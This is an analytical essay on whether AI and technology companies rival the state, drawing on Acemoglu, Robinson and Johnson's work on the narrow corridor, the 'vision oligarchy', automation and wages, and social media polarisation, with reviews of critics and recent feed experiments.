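# AI Companies as Rivals to the State: Private Power in Acemoglu and Johnson's "Power and Progress"

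## State, society and the company: the theory and the "vision oligarchy"

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has written at length on two subjects that bear on the power of AI companies. He and James Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, have studied where liberty comes from and why states so often crush it. He and Simon Johnson, an MIT colleague and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, have studied who steers new technology and who gains from it. The three shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Some readers have combined the two lines of work and concluded that the largest AI companies are becoming new Leviathans, private powers that rival the state. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes used the name Leviathan for the state in his 1651 book. Whether the name fits a company depends on a theory that Acemoglu and Robinson developed to explain governments.

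### The corridor

*The Narrow Corridor* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) starts from John Locke's idea that people are free when they can act without needing anyone's permission. That means, at least, freedom from violence and intimidation. People lose this freedom when nobody can restrain the state and also when the state collapses. Syria is the book's opening example of both. In 2011 crowds rose against Bashar al-Assad's regime. The state then vanished from much of the country, armed groups took its place, and as many as 500,000 people died out of a population of about 18 million.

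The theory places a country along two axes, the power of the state and the power of society. In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, slides for a World Bank talk, Acemoglu and Robinson use "society" to mean people outside the elite, whose power comes from norms against hierarchy and from organising from below. They use "state" to mean both government institutions and the elites who control them.

Where the state is too weak to keep order, the Leviathan is absent. *The Narrow Corridor* gives the example of the Tiv of Nigeria, who used accusations of witchcraft to bring down anyone who gathered too much power. People in such a society escape a tyrant but live in what the book calls a cage of norms, social rules that hold off violence by restricting what everybody may do. A despotic Leviathan is a strong state that society cannot control. The standard example is China, whose despotism the book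 traces back to Shang Yang, an adviser of the fourth century BC who taught that a weak people makes a strong state. A shackled Leviathan is just as strong, but society controls it, as in Britain and the United States.

The corridor is the range of conditions, between despotism and lawlessness, in which state and society stay closely enough matched for liberty to last. A country has to keep moving to remain inside it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. When a government takes on a new task, citizens need new ways to watch it. Once they have organised, they ask the government for more, and it needs more capacity to deliver. Sweden went through this in the Great Depression, when workers and farmers formed a coalition that let the state do much more for them and also kept it answerable.

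Friedrich Hayek feared in the 1940s that governments with such duties would lead their peoples into serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that society can grow along with the state. Pierre Lemieux, in a critical review for the Cato Institute, observes that people have used the book to support calls for more "state capacity". Anyone who wants a stronger state to restrain companies also has to explain who will keep that state in check.

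The book describes countries' paths in words and plots none of them. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four language models score twelve countries from 0 to 10 on each axis, decade by decade up to 2020. The models first listed the events that had strengthened or weakened either side, then gave their scores. In Songhori's reference run, India finishes at about 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state, which makes it a Shackled Leviathan. Lebanon finishes at about 4.8 for society and 1.9 for the state, which makes it a society with barely any state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about 3.2 on both. The two scores match, but both are low, and Songhori still counts the country as an Absent Leviathan.

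These numbers are illustrations. The society scores mostly rise and fall with those of V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings, but the models were almost certainly trained on V-Dem, so that agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy. The state scores' changes from decade to decade barely match V-Dem's.

Neither axis has an obvious place for a company. Songhori's instructions to the models define state power by how far the government reaches into society, and society's power by how far society checks the government. A firm could double in size without affecting either score, unless it changed what officials or citizens could do.

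### Three places for a company

*The Narrow Corridor* is about states, but its idea of liberty also covers private power. In the World Bank slides, Acemoglu and Robinson borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of dominance as having to "live at the mercy of another", who can impose harm at will. A husband or an employer can dominate in this sense as easily as an official. MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, an account of the book with comments from Acemoglu, gives protection from other members of society as one reason for having a state. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that the American federal government was too weak to give that protection to enslaved people and, later, to Black citizens. Acemoglu returned to the point in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He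 argued that being left alone by the government isn't enough, because people also need some protection from those with much greater "physical or other power".

The authors say less about large companies as such. Their World Bank slides list economic concentration and the rise of finance among the problems of rich countries, alongside automation and social media. They propose two remedies, a balance of power and new institutions to check the state. So even here they treat companies as a problem for state and society to deal with, and still see the government as what needs shackles.

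One way to fit companies into the theory is to treat them as a third power that rivals the state. Acemoglu came close to this in 2026, when he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the world's largest corporations are "not regulated at all" and that no current governing philosophy "can stand up to the power of tech". The first claim is overstated, since antitrust, privacy and consumer statutes apply to these firms. He also complained that society had given technology companies a free pass, which is different from a government trying to stop them and failing.

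Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a counterweight imposed from above frees nobody unless ordinary people have some control over it too. They illustrate this with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which the people of Uruk beg the gods for relief from their tyrannical king. The gods create Enkidu, a double as strong as the king, who bars his way and fights him. But the two soon become friends and go off together to kill the guardian of the cedar forest. The argument applies to a rival to the state, which some people might welcome in the hope that it would keep the government in check.

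A company might instead belong to an elite within society, but the authors' definitions make this awkward. Their "society" excludes elites and their "state" includes only the elites who control government institutions, so a rich executive who controls no such institution belongs to neither. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, offers a more useful distinction between *de jure* political power, which comes from laws and constitutions, and *de facto* power, which comes from resources and depends on such things as which groups have organised and which can sway legislators. Together, the two kinds of power shape the rules of the economy and the political institutions of the next period. Those rules affect who gets rich, and wealth then becomes a source of *de facto* power.

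A group that is ahead can use this loop to stay ahead. Acemoglu mentions landowners who invest in influence to counter the normal workings of democracy, and a company with money and lobbyists could do the same without rivalling the state. Private employers can also affect the corridor. In their World Bank talk, Acemoglu and Robinson include forced labour among the conditions that determine how narrow it is.

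The remaining possibility is that the company is a partner of the state, as Enkidu became Gilgamesh's. Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, blames AI's harms on how people were then developing and using it, "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens". He added at the time that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, an essay adapted from their 2023 book, go further and describe authoritarian governments and technology companies "foisting their vision on everybody else". The theory needs no third axis to describe such a partnership, because surveillance tools make the state stronger, citizens lose some of their ability to organise, and the country drifts toward despotism.

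"Rival Leviathan" is a reader's extension of the theory. Acemoglu, Robinson and Johnson use "Leviathan" only for the state, and their writing better supports describing AI companies as the state's partners or as an elite than as its rivals. The extension could still be fair if it rests on what made the original Leviathan dangerous. A state exercises power through armies and taxes, but that power is dangerous when the people subject to it cannot effectively check it through law, by organising or by leaving. "Unshackled power" is a reasonable name for such power, whoever holds it.

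The definition includes leaving because of colonial history. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu explains that colonisers in what became the United States and Australia tried to set up extractive regimes, which were built to take wealth and labour from the population. They failed partly because poorer European settlers could move away to the open frontier.

### The vision oligarchy

Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) open the slides presenting their book, *Power and Progress*, by asking of AI, "Who decides?" Their answer is a "vision oligarchy", a small group of technology leaders whose shared ideas determine which technologies companies build. When the IMF (2025) asked Johnson whether a Big Tech oligarchy was a real concern, he said perhaps not in the traditional sense, but he worried about who controls the vision of what technology can and should do.

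In a traditional oligarchy, a few people own much of the wealth and use it to capture the government. Members of a vision oligarchy are usually rich too, but their distinguishing feature is their influence over the direction of technology. Johnson gives the example of income inequality, which grows or shrinks depending partly on the choice between tools that mostly raise the productivity of highly educated people and tools that do more for people with less schooling.

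Breaking up a rich firm or helping its competitors weakens an economic oligarchy, but it does little to weaken a vision oligarchy if the competitors' founders share the vision. Acemoglu had already warned in *Harms of AI* that promoting competition might not be enough. But he doesn't always separate the two kinds of oligarchy. In remarks summarised in the Open Markets Institute's *The Next American Revolution*, he treated concentrated economic power and concentrated technological power as one threat to self-government.

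Such a group gets its way largely through persuasion. In a reader's summary of the book, Principus defines power as the ability to achieve one's aims and says that economic power, like political power and even coercion, relies on convincing other people. A founder with a plan for a new technology needs investors to pay for it and officials to allow it, and most of them will agree only if they believe in the plan.

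The economics writer Noah Smith found this part of the book bewildering. In *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (Crooked Timber, 2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell replied that Smith had misunderstood Acemoglu and Johnson's account of power and so had given a very incomplete picture of their argument. Farrell conceded a couple of historical points, including one about Henry Ford's attitude to unions. Smith's puzzlement is understandable, because people persuade each other all the time and nobody calls it domination when a good argument wins. Persuasion becomes a worrying form of power when the people who need convincing are few and well placed, and the people who will be harmed cannot answer back.

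Acemoglu and Johnson's cautionary example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter of the Suez Canal. That canal, which opened in 1869 and made him famous, ran through flat desert at sea level, without locks. He then proposed the same kind of canal for Panama, which has hills, heavy rain and tropical diseases. An international congress in Paris backed the sea-level plan in 1879, although some engineers there argued for locks. His company issued shares in December 1880, but the work needed at least four or five times as much capital as they raised. Disease killed large numbers of workers between 1881 and 1889. Lesseps did not switch to a design with locks until 1887, and his company never finished the canal. The Americans took over in 1904. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute 22,000 deaths to Lesseps's hubris.

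Suez persuaded people because it was real evidence of what Lesseps could do, but it was much weaker evidence about Panama than they supposed. The story is better evidence of overconfidence than of domination, because the Panama scheme ended when it failed in public. A technology can also work just as its makers hoped and still leave other people with less say over their lives, and then there is no collapse to correct the makers' vision.

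Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to today's technology companies a vision they call the "AI illusion". Part of it is the technocratic belief that many important decisions are too complex for ordinary people, so men of genius (Acemoglu and Johnson note that they are mostly men) should make them for the common good. On this view, public worry is ignorance that will fade once the technology is part of daily life. The illusion also treats disruption as a virtue, regardless of who is harmed. The same outlook encourages managers to replace people with software, and on social media it turns public debate into something to manipulate and harvest.

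Several examples in "Power and Progress" concern companies and researchers who took data without asking. ImageNet, which has been used to train many image-recognition programs, holds more than 15 million pictures. Its builders gathered them from the internet without permission from the photographers or the people pictured. An investor in a facial-recognition start-up defended collection on this scale by saying that "you can't ban technology". Acemoglu and Johnson reply that limiting surveillance would not ban technology, because technology can advance in other directions.

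Acemoglu and Johnson's evidence for the AI illusion consists mostly of revealing remarks by investors and executives, along with a few cases of companies that acted before asking. It shows that the attitude exists, but not how much it matters compared with profit, which they name as the other cause and which would often push a company in the same direction.

On the other hand, the argument doesn't depend on AI being disappointing. Acemoglu told Cowen in 2026 that the models had advanced faster than he had expected two or three years earlier, and that he would now revise his published estimates of their effect on productivity. If anything, the question of who should decide about a technology becomes more urgent when the technology turns out to be powerful.

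Countervailing power is the ability of organised groups, such as unions, voters and civic associations, to make the powerful change course. Acemoglu and Johnson's hopeful example is AIDS. In the late 1980s there was very little research into a treatment. Activists such as the playwright Larry Kramer changed how the public saw the patients, then organised and demanded research money, despite resistance from politicians and some leading scientists. By the late 1990s new drugs could slow the disease. The example shows that people outside the laboratories can redirect research, but it is a fairly easy case, because the activists were asking for new research and no company had to give up a profitable line of work.

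This leaves three questions to ask about any case. The first is who decides, since a vision oligarchy can set the direction of a technology before anyone else knows there was a choice. A company that decides alone, over the government's objections, looks like a rival of the state. If it decides together with officials, it is closer to a partner, and if it gets its way by influencing legislators, it is doing what elites have long done.

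The next question is who can refuse or reverse the decision, in court, by voting, by striking or by leaving. The last is whether the people affected gain or lose bargaining strength. The Red Queen effect makes this question matter for longer than the other two, because people weakened by one decision are less able to fight the next.

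## The workplace: automation, augmentation and workers' political power

Employers choose most of the technology that people use at work. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu argues that they choose too much technology that replaces workers, and that this could lower wages and weaken democracy. His argument about democracy depends on a model of how machines affect pay.

### Tasks and wages

In the model, producing anything requires a range of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. An insurer, for example, has to read claims, check them against policies, question customers and decide what to pay. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which has two opposing effects on wages. The productivity effect raises wages because the task becomes cheaper, so the company expands and needs more people for the work machines cannot yet do. The displacement effect lowers wages because people have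 fewer tasks left to compete for, so they receive a smaller share of what the company earns. Wages fall if the displacement effect is stronger.

A simple formula that Acemoglu uses later in the paper shows both effects. Output is K^I L^(1−I), where K is the amount of machinery, L the amount of labour and I the share of tasks that machines do. In a competitive market, workers receive the fraction 1 − I of output. Suppose there are 2 units of machinery and 1 of labour. If machines go from doing 50% of tasks to 70%, output rises by 15%, from 1.41 to 1.62, but labour's share drops from 50% to 30% and the wage falls from 0.71 to 0.49. With 20 units of machinery, the same step would raise the wage from 2.24 to 2.44, because labour would be much scarcer relative to machinery and saving it would increase output by more.

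New tasks bring workers back and raise their share, but they may arrive too late for the people who lost the old ones. The economist David Ricardo shared his colleagues' optimism about machinery until 1821, when he wrote that it was often very harmful to workers. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (Alberto Garzón, 2026) recounts Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation that Ricardo had entered the House of Commons and seen what was happening in the cotton industry. By their figures, handloom weavers' real wages fell by at least 25%, and the weavers could not move into growing industries.

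Automation that lowers wages can still make society richer overall if it saves enough labour. Acemoglu's case that automation is excessive relies on a wage floor, which keeps pay above what workers could produce elsewhere. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour, a machine that does the same job costs $18, and the worker could produce only $12 an hour elsewhere. The company saves $2 an hour by buying the machine, but society spends $18 to free up labour worth $12, and is $6 worse off. This kind of loss is most likely with so-so automation, which saves a company just enough to be worth adopting. An opponent of minimum wages could use the same arithmetic to argue for abolishing the floor, but Acemoglu would rather restrain the automation.

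He thinks several habits and incentives push companies toward it. The largest technology companies have business models that centre on replacing people with algorithms. Researchers often aim for "human parity", where a program does a task as well as a person and so can replace that person. Managers who see their job as cutting costs look for savings in the payroll. And the American tax system taxes employers less for buying equipment or software than for hiring somebody to do the same work. The vision oligarchy may explain the first two, but the pressure from costs and taxes would exist without it.

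In this case thousands of employers make the decisions, and none of them looks much like a state. Unlike most subjects of a despot, their workers can leave, but leaving helps less when the other employers in the trade have bought the same software.

### When owners can do without cooperation

To link jobs to democracy, Acemoglu first asks why the owners of capital would share more than the market forces them to. His earlier work with Robinson on the vote suggests an answer. Acemoglu explains in his Nobel lecture that people without the vote still had power if they could credibly threaten revolution, and elites might give them the vote in response. Workers can make the milder threat of not cooperating, whether by striking, slowing down, or withholding what they know.

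In the model, workers expect a wage of w_A. If the market wage is lower, owners can either make up the difference or lose the workers' cooperation, which cuts each worker's productivity to a fraction δ of what it was. The table uses illustrative values of 0.8 for w_A and 0.5 for δ, with 2 units of machinery and 1 of labour as before.

| | Half of tasks automated (I = 0.5) | 70% automated (I = 0.7) |
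|---|---|---|
| Output with cooperation | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| Owners' income if they pay 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Output without cooperation | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Owners' income if they refuse | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Workers' wage if owners refuse | 0.50 | 0.40 |

At I = 0.5, owners do better by paying. At I = 0.7 they do better by refusing, and the switch comes near I = 0.62. (These figures give owners only capital's share, I, of output when they refuse; the paper's formula appears to omit that share, which in this example would make refusal pay at every level of automation.)

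Refusal is wasteful. At I = 0.7, it reduces total output by almost a fifth, and owners gain 0.10 only because workers lose 0.40. No one in the example loses a job. Workers' bargaining power can collapse while they are all still employed, so the unemployment rate is a poor warning of it.

The inference from wages to democracy is less certain than the arithmetic about wages. Owners who need their workers' goodwill have a reason to put up with unions, welfare states and elections, and Acemoglu fears that automation will remove that reason. But workers who can no longer disrupt production can still vote to tax the owners. The danger is that owners will then use their money to make those votes count for less. Citizens' ability to resist would also depend on what the government can do to protesters, including surveil them.

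### Jobs, pay and productivity

The evidence on jobs is mixed. A 2025 study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used payroll records from the company ADP and found that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with other workers. Acemoglu calls Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing potential job losses from AI, but was more cautious himself in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. He saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and said employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely moved. Both could be right, because a company can stop hiring beginners long before its total headcount changes much.

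In the national accounts, labour's share of gross income in the United States has declined since about 2000, and much of the decline came before today's AI was available. The displacement effect would produce a fall like this, but so would other changes, such as higher profits from weak competition. Gross income also includes depreciation, which is high when companies buy many short-lived computers, so labour's share can shrink without machines taking over anyone's tasks.

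Output per hour in American businesses has grown by roughly 2% a year in recent years. If most of the new automation were so-so, productivity growth should be weaker. But 2% is far from explosive growth, and the figure covers the whole economy, most of which has little to do with AI. The two trends together are consistent with automation being useful and workers getting less of the benefit, but they cannot prove it.

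In 2024 Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.53% over ten years. He has since conceded that he missed "agentic AI", systems that carry out long pieces of work by themselves, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'* (2026). In June 2026 he still told Fortune (2026) that huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near. Models have improved so fast that his argument should also be tested on the assumption that he is wrong.

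The case against excessive automation gets much weaker. If the cost of the machine in the earlier example falls from $18 an hour to $2, society gains by using it, even though the dismissed worker can find only $12 worth of work elsewhere. The worker may still be poorer, but the objection is then to how the gain is shared.

Higher output does not remove the political threshold. Suppose output doubles at every level of automation in the table while workers still expect 0.8. Owners would then keep paying until machines did about 86% of the tasks. If workers came to expect twice as much as well, owners would stop at 62%, as before. Once machines do everything, owners have no use for workers' cooperation, however rich the economy has become. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50% to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable, but in the model people can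 become dispensable while they still have jobs.

### Can anyone choose the better technology?

Acemoglu and Johnson write as though companies can choose between technologies that replace workers and technologies that help them. Noah Smith, in *Book review* (2024), found no evidence in "Power and Progress" that this choice exists, and no case in which a union or government had pushed a company to take a different technological path for workers' benefit. The closest example was the unions of the 1960s, which insisted on training for workers who would operate new machinery, but they were adapting to a technology that employers had already chosen.

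The AIDS activists in the same book do not fill this serious gap, because they redirected medical research, which is different from changing what an employer installs. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu describes the menu more formally as a "utility-technology possibilities frontier", the set of ways in which a society could distribute resources with the technology it has and with others it could develop. Institutions, market structures and ideologies help determine where on the frontier a society ends up, and in disruptive periods small differences between societies can have large effects. This makes the claim precise but does not prove it, and someone still has to find the companies that faced such a choice.

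Even if societies can choose between technologies that automate work and technologies that augment it, they may be unable to tell in advance which is which. Electricity created whole industries but also automated much housework, and the telegraph replaced couriers but employed operators. Smith recalls that some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. Acemoglu and Johnson concede much of this. They say that it is hard to distinguish automation from other uses of digital technology, and that taxes on automation are "currently not practical". They suggest testing whether a technology lowers labour's share of the value that a company adds. Smith objects that nobody can apply this test to a technology that does not exist yet. A government could still apply it after the first companies had adopted a technology, and then decide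 whether to support its spread, though by then the technology's makers would be lobbying for it.

Smith also disputes how much harm automation has done. He lists six studies, several of them covering companies or industries in countries such as Canada, Spain and Japan, in which robots or other advanced technologies were associated with higher employment. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had found the opposite for robots when they compared local areas of the United States. Part of the difference may be that a company with robots takes business from rivals without them, so it hires while the industry shrinks. This can't explain all of the difference, because one study on Smith's list found that automation raised employment in local labour markets too. Smith accepts that nobody knows the overall effect of automation on growth and wages.

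The history is also open to dispute. Smith points out that wages in China and Bangladesh rose fast while those countries were installing large numbers of later versions of the British textile machines. He also cites an estimate that British real wages rose by about 12% and output per worker by about 16% between 1770 and 1820, which would make slow productivity growth the main problem. These averages are compatible with the ruin of the handloom weavers, but they are evidence against treating the weavers' experience as typical, even of their own time.

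In August 2026 Smith also accused Acemoglu of inconsistency. Acemoglu and three co-authors had just published a paper that linked low birth rates to faster wage growth in American local areas, on the theory that a scarcity of young workers encourages labour-saving technology. That theory implies that automation can raise wages, whereas "Harms of AI" warns that it may lower them. The formula above allows both, since automation lowered the wage when there were 2 units of machinery per unit of labour and raised it when there were 20. Smith's complaint is still partly justified, because Acemoglu's low forecasts for AI would leave little extra productivity to make up for an ageing population.

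### Remedies, and who could win them

Taxing labour and capital more equally is the easiest of Acemoglu and Johnson's remedies to defend against Smith. It only stops rewarding employers for choosing a machine over a person who costs the same, so no official has to guess what an invention will do. Subsidies for worker-friendly technology are harder to defend, for the reasons already given. Acemoglu and his colleagues have also proposed building public expertise in AI and steering its adoption in education and health care. In 2026 they added antitrust enforcement and intellectual-property protection for workers' expertise, according to the Dhaka Courier. Such protection could help workers bargain, because they could withhold the knowledge used to train a system before it replaced them.

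Smith would rather let companies invent what they like and raise labour's share afterwards. He suggests industry-wide bargaining, "co-determination" (giving employees a say in running companies), and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. He notes that the subsidies would also reward companies for finding technologies that make workers more valuable, so the two sides are closer than the tone of the review suggests. But a subsidy lasts only as long as a government is willing to tax owners for it, and Acemoglu's model gives a reason to worry that this willingness won't last. Industry-wide bargaining and co-determination are more durable because they give workers some power of their own.

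In his 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, Acemoglu describes shared prosperity as the main promise that held liberal democracies together. He argues that the promise failed as economies became postindustrial. In his account, educated people took over the centre-left, and much of the working class moved to the right. He said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that left liberalism, his own tradition, was partly to blame. Besides "pro-worker AI", he calls for more redistribution, a stronger safety net, limits on the dominance of big technology companies and a stronger voice for workers.

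On 17 August 2026 The Economist published a hostile review of the book and a longer article that called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". Il Post's *L'"Economist" contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) noted that the article relied on anonymous remarks for its claims about his standing among economists, and that Smith was the only critic it named on that point. Smith says the magazine took his words from a tweet and never contacted him. Acemoglu called the article a "hit piece". Much of it concerned his other work, such as his data on colonial settlers. Its criticism relevant to AI was that his productivity forecast was too low, which he had already partly conceded. Even a higher forecast would give workers no reason to feel more secure about their bargaining power.

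The historian Marc Levinson makes a different objection in Engelsberg Ideas' *The wrong prescription for liberal democracy's ills* (2026). He thinks the underlying problem is a lack of productivity, which Acemoglu's "working-class liberalism" would not cure. Growth makes it easier to satisfy everybody, but it does not guarantee that workers gain, as the fall from 0.71 to 0.49 in the first example shows. Labour's share of American income has also declined since about 2000 while productivity grew. But a smaller share of a larger income can still be a pay rise, so the American figures do not refute Levinson.

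From the left, Garzón defends Acemoglu's attention to workers' interests and thinks it explains The Economist's anger, but finds his proposals too vague. Gerard Di Trolio, in Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), wants a fuller account of class and of how workers organise. The cooperation model also lacks an account of organising. It treats δ, the productivity of workers who have stopped cooperating, as fixed, but in practice δ depends on whether workers can organise and sustain a stoppage. If they could cut their productivity to a quarter of its normal level, rather than the half assumed in the example, owners would keep paying until machines did about 74% of the tasks, up from 62%. Unions could delay that point in this way, but they would have to organise while employers still needed their members.

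## Social media: companies that run the public forum

People have to find out that others share their complaints before they can organise. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the forums where this happens the public sphere. His models were British coffeehouses and French salons, where people could form associations, influence policy and debate matters of general interest without a strict hierarchy. Acemoglu and Johnson recall early hopes that the internet would open such a forum to far more people. They think the advertising business and the AI illusion have worked against that outcome.

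Much public debate now takes place on platforms owned by a few companies. "Harms of AI" uses three simple models to explain how these platforms could weaken society's side of the corridor. The models concern the price of personal data, the sorting of users into like-minded groups, and people's willingness to talk about politics.

### Cheap data, echo chambers and gossip

Suppose Ann and Ben are very similar, and each would want $10 to give up their privacy completely. If the correlation between their data is 0.95, a platform that has Ben's data can already predict about 90% of the variation in Ann's (0.95 squared). She has only about a tenth of her privacy left to sell, so she will accept roughly $1. Ben is in the same position, so the platform gets both sets of data for about $2. As the correlation approaches 1, the price approaches zero, however much they value privacy. If the data are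 worth $12 to the platform, it makes a profit of $10, while Ann and Ben lose privacy they value at $20.

The low price depends on each of them expecting the other to sell. If Ben refused, Ann would want the full $10 again, so the two would do much better if they could agree to hold out together.

In a column for VoxEU, Acemoglu explains that these "data externalities" arise when people reveal things about their friends or about other users in the same narrow demographic group. He worries that companies will use what they learn to manipulate people. One of his examples is the American retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant and sent them disguised advertisements for baby products.

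The same data help a platform predict who agrees with whom. In the echo-chamber model, a user who receives an article can share it immediately or first check whether it is true. Checking takes effort, and users have less reason to do it when the article fits their beliefs and their friends are unlikely to challenge it. False stories therefore spread further among like-minded people.

A platform that maximises engagement gains from echo chambers only when unreliable news is common. Suppose it can show each story either to 100 people with mixed views, who catch and stop every false one, or to 60 people who agree with it and never check. If 10% of stories are false, the mixed audience averages 90 readers per story, and the platform has no reason to create an echo chamber. If half are false, the mixed audience averages only 50, and the echo chamber produces more engagement.

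*AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) adds political parties to the theory. In the paper's model, a more polarised electorate makes the parties more polarised. This does not happen where one party is dominant, because platforms there profit most from subscriptions. The harm therefore depends on how a platform earns money as well as on what its software can do.

The gossip model explains why people might stop sharing political news altogether. A person can share either news, which might persuade a neighbour, or gossip, which is simply enjoyable. Suppose the neighbour starts out thinking that a story is as likely to be true as false. Honest people pass it on only if it is true, but extremists pass it on regardless. If the neighbour thinks there is a probability q that the sender is an extremist, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the story is true is 1/(1 + q). The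 sender has raised the neighbour's belief by 1/(1 + q) − 1/2, and will share news rather than gossip only if

v_N (1/(1 + q) − 1/2) > v_G,

where v_N is the value of persuading somebody and v_G is the value of gossip.

If v_N is three times v_G, people share news as long as q is below 0.2. Sharing news is worth 1.23 times as much as sharing gossip at q = 0.1, but only 0.81 times as much at q = 0.3. In the second case, an honest sender stops sharing political news because the neighbour no longer trusts what honest senders say.

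The cut-off is this sharp only because everyone in the model is alike. Someone who values persuasion four times as much as gossip would keep going until q reached one third. In a real population, the people who care most about politics would be the last to stop. If many of them were extremists, their neighbours would have even more reason for distrust.

### Who controls the feed

The argument holds only if companies decide what people see, their decisions polarise people, and this polarisation makes people less able to organise. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, because a company could control the feed without polarising anyone, and polarised people can be very good at organising.

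Acemoglu and Johnson's main example of control is an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Facebook hid between 10% and 90% of these posts, depending on the user. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results in 2014.

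The measured effects were tiny, although "Power and Progress" reports "lasting adverse effects". Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Across all the comparisons, the effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers counted words in people's own posts during that week, and found that users who saw fewer emotional posts were less expressive on the following days. These results are weak evidence about anyone's mood and no evidence of lasting harm. In the half of the experiment that hid negative posts, people's writing became slightly more cheerful, which is the opposite of what the book describes.

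The researchers anticipated this objection and argued that small effects add up on a network of Facebook's size, in this case to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This is a fair point about public health, but the effect on any one person is still small.

The book's case is stronger on consent, because the experiment is much better evidence of unshackled power than of emotional damage. Facebook relied on its general data policy and never asked these users for permission. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. He also noted that the American rule protecting research subjects did not bind a private company, and he stood by the decision to publish. Facebook therefore decided alone, and its users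 could not refuse because they did not know about the experiment.

### Whether feeds polarise people

Around the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on experiments whose main results appeared in 2023. The researchers gave some users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. The changes altered what people saw, but the researchers found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

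Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong way to test its influence, which might persist afterwards. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, without the company's involvement, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

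Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This could also explain Meta's null results. It matters for the question of who can refuse, because users who leave the algorithmic feed are still partly influenced by it.

Yet neither switch changed affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party. The rightward shift is also not evidence that Elon Musk, X's owner, imposed his politics on the feed, and it may not have been planned by anyone. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before he bought the company.

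Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed feeds more selectively in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, whose final version appeared in Science in 2025. During the 2024 campaign, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people, targeting posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week with far fewer such posts, participants rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero.

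*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It tried five alternative rankings over six months on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, again through a browser extension. Some rankings favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from credible outlets. Together they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. American polarisation has been growing by roughly 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth. The potential effect may be larger, since the researchers could not change feeds on phones or what politicians and other creators chose to post.

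Laboratory work supports the mechanism behind echo chambers. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that reward engagement, the combination that worries Acemoglu, polarised audiences. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes experiments in which talking in like-minded groups increased hostility and talking in mixed groups reduced it. On real platforms, though, the measured effects are small and depend on what the researchers change. The experiments show that feeds can polarise people, but not that feeds caused most of the polarisation of recent decades.

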